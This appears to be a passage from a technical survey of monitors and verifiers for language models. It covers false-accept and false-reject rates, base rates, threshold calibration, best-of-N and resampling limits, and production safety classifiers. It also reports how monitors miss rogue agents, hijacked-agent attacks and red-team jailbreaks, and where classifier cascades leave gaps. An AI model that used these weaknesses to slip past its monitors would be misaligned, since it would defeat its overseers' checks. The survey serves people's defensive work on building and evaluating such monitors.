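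Once a developer knows both rates, they can also correct the monitor's raw pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true accuracy = (pass rate − *a*) / J

A judge with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1 has a J of 0.6. If it passes 48% of one generator's answers, that generator's true accuracy is (0.48 − 0.3)/0.6, or 30%. If it passes 84% of another's, the true accuracy is 90%. The uncorrected pass rates overstate the weaker generator's accuracy, understate the stronger one's, and shrink the gap between them from 60 percentage points to 36.

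The correction depends on accurate estimates of *a* and *b*. Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error implies that, for this judge with a pass rate of 70%, a developer needs about 550 labelled outputs, half good and half bad, for an interval ten percentage points wide. They suggest labelling ten outputs of each kind first, then using the preliminary error rates to decide how to split the remaining labels. For example, if most outputs are bad, uncertainty about *a* matters more, so more of the labels should go to bad outputs.

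### When bad outputs are rare

A monitor with low error rates can still be wrong about most of what it stops. Suppose a monitor has *a* = 10% and *b* = 1%, which gives a J of 0.89. The table shows its results at two base rates.

| | 1 bad output in 100 | 1 bad output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bad outputs among them | 100 | 100 |
| Bad outputs stopped | 90 | 90 |
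| Good outputs stopped | 99 | 9,999 |
| Share of stops that are right | 48% | 0.9% |
| Share of passed outputs that are bad | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but in the second there are about 100 times as many good outputs for each bad one, so false alarms swamp the real ones. A short formula gives the result for any base rate:

right stops per wrong stop = (1 − *a*)/*b* × bad outputs per good output

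Here (1 − *a*)/*b* is 90. With one bad output for every 99 good ones, the monitor makes 90/99, or 0.91, right stops for each wrong one. If only one output in 10,000 were bad, *b* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half of the stops to be right. Reducing *a* to zero would hardly help, because it would raise the number of right stops only from 90 to 100 for every 100 bad outputs.

The share of a monitor's alerts that are correct means little without the base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, reports that a language model judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the runs in the test were rogue, about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. If 1% of runs were rogue, about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

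Estimating the base rate is often the hardest part. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that look for invalid citations, cites a study that found problems in 53 of 4,841 papers at a machine learning conference. But the tools check individual citations, not whole papers, and a much smaller share of citations is invalid. Assuming that 2% of citations are invalid, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. Even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each invalid citation it caught. The base rate doesn't affect which tool comes out best, so a benchmark can still help a developer choose one.

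Measured error also depends on how difficult the good cases in the test are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a random bad case gets a more suspicious score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, with attacks making up 2% of cases, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one. The share of alerts that were correct was 11.7% when all the good cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor can rank cases well and still not give usable alarms at a low false-alarm rate.

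Counting flags also overstates the number of bad outputs when they are rare. If one output in 1,000 is bad, the monitor in the table would flag about 10.9 in 1,000, nearly 11 times the true number, almost entirely because of *b*. The correction formula can remove this bias if *b* is known precisely. The wrongly flagged items may not be entirely harmless, though. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, expert reviewers judged most such items borderline.

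### Setting the threshold

For a monitor that gives a score, a stricter threshold lowers *a* and raises *b*. Choosing the threshold that just meets a false-alarm limit on the labelled sample is risky, because the false-alarm rate on that sample may, by chance, be lower than the true rate.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, allow for this with a method called conformal risk control, which gives their CRC Monitor its name. A separate model scores the output after each step, with low scores meaning danger, and the system raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold. To set the threshold, the developer takes *n* good outputs and counts how many of them, *k*, would set off an alarm at each possible value. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which

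(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 100 good outputs and a limit of 5%, *k* can be at most 4, although the raw count would allow 5. If each good output's lowest score is ranked from low to high, the threshold is therefore the fifth score.

The count covers whole outputs because a long output gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of good 50-step outputs would trigger at least one.

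The formula keeps false alarms under the limit on average over many calibration samples, so any one sample may still give a threshold that is too strict. A second version needs more data but keeps false alarms under the limit for all but a small chosen share of samples, say 5%. With 100 good outputs and a limit of 5%, the second version would allow no false alarms in the sample. For a limit of 1%, the first version needs at least 99 good outputs and the second at least 299, even if none of them sets off an alarm.

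The same method can limit missed detections instead, using bad outputs to set the threshold. Whichever error is limited, the rate of the other depends on how well the scores separate good outputs from bad ones. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, reports that with false alarms limited to 20%, CRC Monitor caught about 80% of wrong mathematics solutions by Mistral-7B, a weak model, and about 75% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. It caught 99.5% of harmful outputs in a dataset the scoring model was specifically trained for, but only 32% of harmful conversations in another, where the scores came from a general safety classifier. A more complicated method, e-valuator, caught 54% of those conversations but raised its alarms later.

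The base rate of wrong solutions matters here too. Mistral solved 26% of the problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90%. If false alarms were exactly at the 20% limit, about 92% of the alarms on Mistral's solutions would be right, but only about 29% of those on Claude's.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the scoring model with the generator's confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the confidence measure caught around half of Mistral's wrong solutions, while the scoring model caught over 90%.

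The guarantee holds only if later outputs resemble the calibration sample. A new generator or a new group of users can break it. It also applies only to good outputs as a whole, so a monitor can stay under a 5% limit while stopping a much larger share of the good answers in one language or on one subject.

### What audits have found

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three widely used rule-based mathematics checkers on answers to problems from four datasets. The checkers recognised 86% to 93% of correct answers, as noted earlier, but only 78% to 88% on the hardest dataset.

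The claim that such checkers are rarely wrong when they accept an answer is about precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision also depends on the share of all answers that are correct, so high precision does not imply a low *a*. On one of the datasets, a small language model judge had a precision of 99.3% over all answers and recognised 95.6% of the correct ones. When it judged only the answers that a rule had not accepted, its precision was 80% and it recognised 47% of the correct ones. A developer who wants to use such a judge after a rule needs the second pair of figures.

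*Where the Verifier Fails* uses a method that needs no labels. It rewrites 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection must be an error. This method produced the range of 53.8% to 95.2% given earlier for four checker configurations. Two of these were settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. For the library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, which are easy to fix. These percentages are not estimates of *b*, because real generators don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often.

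The audit also counted crashes separately from rejections. One checker gave a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten answers, but accepted every one it processed. Counting its crashes as rejections would make its rules look poor. The same checker ignored differences of up to 0.01%, so it treated 10,001 as equal to 10,000. When the audit changed answers to be off by one, the checker accepted all of them if the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none if it was smaller. Its average acceptance rate for off-by-one answers was 16% over all the numbers tested, which hides the jump at 10,000.

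Test suites are harder to audit, because someone has to find the wrong programs that pass. *Checking the Checkers* cites an automated search on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the search found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A generator's ordinary wrong fixes could pass much less often, because the 28.5% includes every task where the search found even one such fix.

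For models used as monitors, the survey gives several pairs of error rates. The last two columns follow from them by calculation.

| Monitor and material | *a* | *b* | J | Share of accepted outputs that are good, if half of all outputs are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Language model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 71% |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 | 90% |
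| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 | 83% |
| Mathematics reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 97% |

The reward model has a lower J than the rubric judges, but a larger share of the answers it accepts are good, which J alone does not show. It therefore suits a developer who can tolerate discarding good answers. The rows can't be used to rank the monitors, because the tests used different material and different labels. Researchers compared the rubric judges with a panel of stronger models. For the reward model, they made the bad answers by artificially corrupting text, and mistakes that a generator makes naturally may be harder to spot.

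### Why a measurement expires

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The share of wrong answers accepted, *a*, therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83 for the same monitor. The pattern was similar for nearly all the monitors and for questions of knowledge and logic.

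This is probably because weak generators contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong ones tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. A separate model used to detect surface-level errors found fewer as generators got stronger.

Fewer wrong answers can reach the user even when *a* is higher, because a stronger generator makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak generator is right half the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and *b* is 10% for both. Out of 1,000 answers, the monitor would pass 160 wrong ones from the weak generator and 83 from the strong one. But filtering would raise the weak generator's accuracy from 50% to 74%, and the strong generator's only from 90% to 90.7%. With the strong generator, the monitor would still cost money to run but bring almost no benefit, and a developer relying on the measurement made with the weak generator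 would not notice.

A stronger monitor may not help much. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when checking strong generators. Both models are now old, and a current monitor might do better, but a developer would have to measure again to find out.

The mix of questions also affects *b*. *Checking the Checkers* reports from the same study that monitors rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Monitors often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. If users start asking harder questions, *b* can rise even if neither model changes.

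Checkers with an answer key may be less affected, but there is less evidence about them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that a rule-based checker recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger generators, because those generators solved complex problems whose answers can take many forms. This raises *b*, whereas the effect Zhou and colleagues found on strong generators raises *a*.

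A judge's error rates can also differ between generators of similar strength, which undermines the correction described earlier. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on multiple-choice questions. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.094 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, and the interval for the second figure included zero. On mathematics, the figures were 0.516 and 0.397, a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

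Because the correction divides by J, a low J magnifies any error in the estimated rates. In one comparison, using the same rates for two generators gave a confident result that favoured the wrong one. Fiedler therefore advises measuring J separately for each generator and reporting it with an interval. If the interval for the difference in J excludes zero, the developer shouldn't use the same rates for both generators. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that they can share rates, since a sample can be too small to detect a real difference.

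### What to report

Developers who fine-tune a generator with a monitor face this problem continuously, because each update changes the outputs the monitor judges. *Checking the Checkers*, published in October 2026, proposes a reporting protocol for such work, based on weaknesses in the 58 studies it surveys.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Its name, version and settings; how often it returns a verdict; whether it judges steps or whole answers; any limit on output length; and, separately, the grader used for the final evaluation |
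| Monitor errors | *a* and *b*, or J with an interval, on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or follow a pattern; results of attempts to fool the monitor; the share of invalid responses |
| Training | A more trusted reward alongside the monitor's; the last version of the generator as well as the best; success in one attempt and in several; variation between repeated runs |
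| Evaluation | More than one family of generators; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; tests newer than the generator, with a check for leaked questions; results by problem and category |
| Training without an answer key | How often the rewards match the correct answers, as well as how often the substitute labels do |
| Data | Checked reference answers; training examples filtered by true correctness; the monitor's individual verdicts and the code |

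Measuring at both the start and the end of training would reveal a decline like the one Zhou and colleagues found. The more trusted reward helps because a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works during training. The survey also warns against treating variety in a generator's outputs as a sign of healthy training. Its protocol has no entry for the base rate in use, so a developer who also plans to use the monitor as a filter should add one.

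## Using the monitor to choose, retry or repair answers

A developer who knows *a* and *b* can work out how much a monitor will improve the answers users receive, and when further attempts stop helping. The methods in this section leave the generator unchanged and use more computing power on each question.

### Three patterns

In best-of-N, the generator writes N separate answers to the same question, say 16. The monitor scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The amount of compute needed is known in advance, and the generator can write all the answers at once. But the system returns an answer even if all 16 are bad.

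In resampling, also called rejection sampling, the generator writes one answer and the monitor accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the generator starts again from the original question without seeing the rejected answer. This continues until the monitor accepts an answer or the system reaches a limit on attempts. If it reaches the limit, the system can decline to answer. Hard questions usually take more attempts than easy ones, so response times vary.

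In repair, the monitor also writes a criticism, such as "step 3 divides by a number that could be zero", because a score alone doesn't show what to fix. The generator receives the question, its answer and the criticism, and writes a revised answer, which the monitor then checks.

### The founding experiment

Cobbe and colleagues established best-of-N with a trained monitor in 2021. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. They then had the fine-tuned generator write 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. A separate verifier learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was right. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

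With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to making the model 30 times larger. However, writing and checking 100 solutions with the small models takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model. With small training sets the verifier did not help, probably because it memorised right answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning.

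Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem grew to 400, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which is a more serious problem when a generator is trained on the score. They also got better results by taking a vote among the final answers of several top-ranked solutions. With 100 solutions, using the top three to five worked best.

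Best-of-N also needs a generator whose answers vary. Longer fine-tuning made the generator's single best guess more accurate but made it less likely that at least one of 100 guesses was right, so Cobbe and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data. If only one of the two models can be large, it should be the generator, because a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier.

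### Why more attempts stop helping

Suppose that a share *p* of the generator's answers to a question is right. Of all its answers, the monitor accepts *p*(1 − *b*) that are right and (1 − *p*)*a* that are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

If a monitor accepts 20% of wrong answers (*a* = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (*b* = 0.1), the share of accepted answers that are right depends on the generator's accuracy. When 40% of the generator's answers are right, that share is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%. When only 5% of the generator's answers are right, it is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.19), or 19%.

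The formula does not include the number of attempts. Each attempt is a new draw from the same mixture of right and wrong answers, so more attempts make the monitor more likely to accept an answer but do not make an accepted answer more likely to be right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for a monitor that never rejects a right answer.

The monitor multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by (1 − *b*)/*a*, which is 4.5 here. This removes 58% of the errors when *p* is 0.4 but only 15% when *p* is 0.05, so the monitor helps least on the hardest questions. The result may be even worse in practice, because *b* tends to rise with difficulty. If *b* were 0.49, the rate Zhou and colleagues found on their hardest problems, the share of accepted answers that are right when *p* is 0.05 would fall from 19% to 12%.

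Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that a user receives a right answer within N attempts. It is the share from the formula above, multiplied by the chance that the monitor accepts at least one of the N answers:

chance of a right answer = share right among accepted × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

Here *s* is the share of all answers the monitor accepts, which is 0.48 when *p* is 0.4 and 0.235 when *p* is 0.05. The table applies this to 1,000 questions of each kind.

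| Attempts allowed | Easier questions (*p* = 0.4): right | Easier questions: wrong | Harder questions (*p* = 0.05): right | Harder questions: wrong | Share of all accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 120 | 45 | 190 | 57% |
| 5 | 721 | 240 | 141 | 597 | 51% |
| 20 | 750 | 250 | 191 | 805 | 47% |

However many attempts are allowed, 75% of the accepted answers to the easier questions are right, compared with 19% for the harder ones. But the overall share of accepted answers that are right falls as more attempts are allowed, because later attempts mostly add answers to the harder questions. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is two attempts, and with a limit of 20 the harm outweighs the good.

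*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in code. Models of different strengths wrote at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval. The original tests acted as the monitor, and the extended tests showed which of the accepted solutions were correct. Accepted solutions from weaker models were more often wrong. For some of these models, accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked solution from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let them match GPT-4o.

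Stroebl and colleagues then scored one point for each correct solution and subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that the tests accepted. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. As in the table, models solved the easy problems in a few attempts, and later attempts were on hard ones.

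The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Much of the difference between weak and strong models came from programming problems whose tests were poor. The experiments covered only short programs and didn't include repair. They are good evidence of a limit on plain resampling, but that limit changes when the tests improve.

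Iyengar's results support the limit and are consistent with those of Stroebl and colleagues, though the two use "false positive rate" differently. On the same HumanEval data, Iyengar reports a rate of 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This is the wrong acceptance rate *a*, whereas Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch but rarer, so this share can be lower even when *a* is higher. If Vicuna solved 10% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 90%, about 12% of Vicuna's accepted solutions would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

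The gap between finding a right answer and selecting it can be large. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems when given thousands of attempts per problem, but choosing its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

Extra attempts don't remove faulty reasoning either. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with human marking that also checked the reasoning. The gap between the two persisted as the number of samples grew.

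### Choosing the threshold and the number of attempts

Unlike more attempts, a stricter threshold can raise the share of accepted answers that are right, because it changes *a* and *b*. Suppose a stricter setting lowers *a* from 0.2 to 0.02 and raises *b* from 0.1 to 0.6. On the questions where *p* is 0.05, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 19% to 51%. The average number of attempts needed, 1/*s*, rises from about 4 to 26.

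Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *ROC-n-reroll* that as the threshold gets stricter, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on *p* and on the ratio (1 − *b*)/*a* at the strictest settings. The limit is 100% if some right answers score higher than every wrong one, and lower if the monitor also gives its top score to some wrong answers. Best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows, because picking the highest-scoring of a very large number of answers works like a very strict threshold.

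A trial that samples only a few answers does not reveal this limit, because lenient and strict thresholds depend on different parts of the monitor's range of scores. Dorner and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B to monitor a smaller model's answers to school mathematics problems. The system was equally accurate with either monitor when it sampled few answers, but its accuracy clearly differed between the two when it sampled more. A developer therefore has to test a monitor with the number of attempts they plan to use.

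Dorner and colleagues also proved that, for the same average number of answers, resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N if answers with higher scores are always more likely to be right. In their experiments, resampling was more accurate when the number of answers was small, and best-of-N caught up as the number grew. Under the same condition on scores, best-of-N cannot become less accurate as N grows. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall after 400 solutions, which suggests that, on some problems, the solutions their verifier scored highest were less likely to be right than those it scored slightly lower.

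A monitor can reduce the number of problems solved if the generator has only one attempt. Iyengar found that a programming agent with one attempt and no monitor fixed 32.5% of a set of real software bugs. Adding a language model that had to approve each fix lowered this to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. The best policy was to use no monitor with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. These results count only the bugs fixed, so a developer who would rather have no fix than a wrong one might still want the monitor.

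The threshold also needs resetting when the generator changes, although ordinary test suites have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on answers from a smaller and a larger Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted a larger share of the larger Llama's wrong answers than of the smaller one's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 accepted a larger share of the larger Llama's wrong answers, which is what chance would produce.

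The best way to select answers differs between tasks too. On competition mathematics problems, choosing the answer that a combination of monitors scored highest was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges chose. On the science test GPQA, selecting by the same scores was right about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge. Iyengar therefore recommends labelling a small pilot sample and using it to choose the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. Across the tasks tested, this came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice on some task.

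### Asking for several votes

Another way to improve *a* and *b* is to check each answer more than once. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call their version repeated checking with regeneration. Each answer goes to *n* checkers, which are separate calls to the same model with the same prompt. Their votes can differ because the model's replies vary at random. If at least *k* checkers approve, the user receives the answer. Otherwise, the generator writes a new one from scratch.

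In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a scripted user who insisted on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. A single check approved 20.6% of the wrong answers and 72.9% of the right ones, so *a* was 0.206 and *b* was 0.271. With one check per answer, the formula implies that 31.6% of accepted answers would be wrong.

If six checkers vote independently, 10.7% of wrong answers and 95.1% of right ones will get at least three approvals. Voting therefore lowers *a* to 0.107 and *b* to 0.049, and the predicted share of accepted answers that are wrong falls to 15.5%. When Watts and Sokol ran the system until it had accepted 1,000 answers, 15.6% of them were wrong, and the cost per accepted answer was 6.6 times that of an unchecked one.

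The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but the results fit a threshold of three. With four, the same formula predicts that the system would accept 31% of all answers and that 3.7% of those accepted would be wrong. It actually accepted 1,000 of 2,405, or 42%, close to the 43% expected with a threshold of three.

The other test used a customer service chatbot told to keep a password secret. Under one attack, it revealed the password in 11 of 50 replies. With six checkers, 3.2% of accepted replies revealed it, which falls between Watts and Sokol's two estimates of 2.2% and 4.2%.

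Both estimates assume that each new answer is drawn independently of the rejected ones, and that the checkers' votes on any given answer are independent. Separate calls to the same model can meet these conditions. The simpler estimate also assumes that checkers approve all wrong answers at one rate and all right answers at another, which is much less realistic. If each checker has a 60% chance of approving a particular wrong answer, at least three of six will approve it 82% of the time, so voting makes this error more likely to get through.

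Watts and Sokol's more cautious estimate allows for such differences by checking each sampled answer 50 times and giving it its own approval rate. But it still assumes that the sample represents everything the generator might write. On the mathematics problem, this estimate implies that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked answer. A sample of 100 answers can't support that claim, because a wrong answer that makes up 1% of the generator's output has a 37% chance of not appearing in it. If the checkers approved that wrong answer as often as right ones, at least one in 39 accepted answers would be wrong, however many checkers voted.

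Watts and Sokol prove that failures become exponentially rarer as spending rises, but their proof avoids this problem by assuming that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this. Using different models as checkers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can miss the same errors. Iyengar found that using nine judge calls instead of one raised scores by up to 4.8 percentage points on GPQA but by almost nothing on competition mathematics, where a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

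### Repairing an answer

Repair can get past the limit on resampling because revising an answer can make it more likely to be right, while resampling keeps drawing from the same mixture. Suppose a monitor accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If useful criticism raises the share of right answers from 5% to 30%, then 66% of the answers the monitor accepts will be right, up from 19%. However, if the monitor reports an error that isn't there, the generator may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

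Even a very short criticism can direct the next attempt. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, built a small verifier for systems that look up information before answering. If the verifier judges the retrieved text unhelpful, the system searches again. If it judges that the answer fails to use that text, the system writes a new answer. If it finds neither problem, the system returns the existing answer. The system withholds the answer if the verifier still finds a fault after a set number of rounds, up to three in the tests. With extra rounds, more correct answers were accepted, but a slightly smaller share of the accepted answers was correct, much as in the table above.

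*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a fuller version of repair. A verifier writes a "bug report" that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification. An optional review removes items that are not real problems, and the generator then revises its solution. The system repeats the check many times because any one check can miss an error or invent one. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), this method solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, far more than the models solved without it.

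### Where these methods stand

By 2025, best-of-N was in commercial use. Dorner and colleagues note that Anthropic used it in a "high compute" mode for Claude 4. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reported that having Gemini 1.5 Pro sample many answers and check them itself raised its performance above that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that scoring classifiers were more practical for ordinary compute budgets than monitors that write out their checks.

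In 2026, much of the work on research mathematics uses repair. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a growing number of systems that repeatedly write, criticise and revise proofs. One of them, Aletheia, uses a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think. It solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose solutions were unpublished at the time.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives two examples in which a system with a monitor solved a problem that a model without one did not. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof, while Rethlas, a generator and verifier built on GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. On another problem, GPT-6 Astra failed even with an expert's guidance, while Pharos, a team of agents using the same model, found a new proof in 20 hours. These are selected cases, and the systems do more than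 check proofs, so the examples don't show how much of the success came from the monitor.

Few attempts at research problems succeed, so the limit on accepted answers still matters here. The verifier in *QED* (2026), which is kept separate from the prover to avoid circular reasoning, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. If it wrongly accepted 4% of bad proofs, about eight of those 17 would be wrong. *ReasFlow* (2026) returns rejected proofs with a report of the problems until they pass, but it still requires people to check the final result.

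Some systems also store intermediate claims that a language model has accepted and use them in later proofs, so one wrong acceptance can affect many results. A formal proof checker such as Lean largely avoids this because its *a* is practically zero for the formal statement. Accepted proofs therefore stay reliable however many attempts the generator needs.

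## Using the monitor to block answers in a public service

A monitor in a public chatbot has less time to act than the systems in the previous section because users expect an answer to start appearing almost at once. Nearly all of their requests are harmless, but a few people try hard to get past the monitor. The developer has to decide what the monitor reads, when it acts, what happens to a request it blocks, and whether to tell the user.

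### What a live filter has to decide

A monitor that reads only the prompt can block a request before the generator runs. However, it has to predict what the generator would answer, and a question about chlorine could lead to a safe answer or a dangerous one. A monitor that reads only the answer checks what the user would receive, but it lacks the context to interpret a reply like "the second one would work better". A monitor that reads both avoids these problems but has to process more text.

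If the monitor scores only complete answers, the user sees nothing until the answer is finished, which takes 15 seconds for a 600-word answer written at 40 words a second. Most chat services instead show the answer as the generator writes it, so the monitor has to score unfinished text repeatedly. It can stop an answer partway, but the user may already have read the part shown. Each new score is also another chance of a false alarm, as with the 50-step outputs described earlier.

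When the monitor flags a request, the system can refuse it, send it to a weaker model or refer it to a person. Sending it to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive, because a harmless question still gets an answer. A person can weigh the context but needs time. If a filter flagged 500 of every million exchanges and a reviewer spent three minutes on each, the reviews would take 25 hours per million exchanges. That is manageable when the review happens later, but far too slow when a user is waiting for a reply. People can also check users in advance. Anthropic, for example, lets security and life science professionals apply for less restrictive filters.

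### Turning a written policy into a filter

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The chemical weapons list, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals.

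A language model without safety training first writes requests in every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The developers then have the examples translated and reworded, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in many forms. They add machine-written attempts to get past a filter, as well as ordinary harmless text collected from contractors. Finally, they fine-tune language models on the whole collection.

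To change the policy, the developers rewrite the list, generate new examples and retrain. Sharma and colleagues found that the permitted categories were essential for limiting wrong refusals.

The 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. At every token, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. In a sample of prompts from red-teamers, who were paid to look for weaknesses, 14% succeeded against a model with only its ordinary safety training. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

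An early prototype was far too strict for public use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the permitted categories, reset the thresholds, varied the training examples more and used a smaller model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the new system blocked 95% of attempts to get past it, compared with 14% for the same Claude model without classifiers. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more than the model without classifiers, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

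The 0.38-point figure is for a policy on chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider policy, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals also rose more on questions about chemistry than on traffic as a whole.

### Making the filter cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the next version, which first changed what the monitor reads. A single "exchange classifier" checks the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as it is generated, always with the prompt as context. This uses 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model now reads the answers.

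To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade. A small model reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger model, which decides whether to block them. In Google's cascade, described earlier, the first stage can also make the final decision when its score is very high. In Cunningham's, the first stage can only escalate, so an exchange is blocked only if both models flag it. Compared with using either model alone, this blocks fewer harmless exchanges but misses more harmful ones.

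Suppose the first stage misses 2% of harmful exchanges, and the second misses 10% of the harmful ones it receives. The cascade then stops 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%, of harmful exchanges, so *a* is about 12%, which is worse than for either stage alone. Suppose also that the first stage flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly blocks 0.5% of those. Then *b* is only 0.05%. The first stage must therefore miss almost no harmful exchanges, but it can raise many false alarms, so Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

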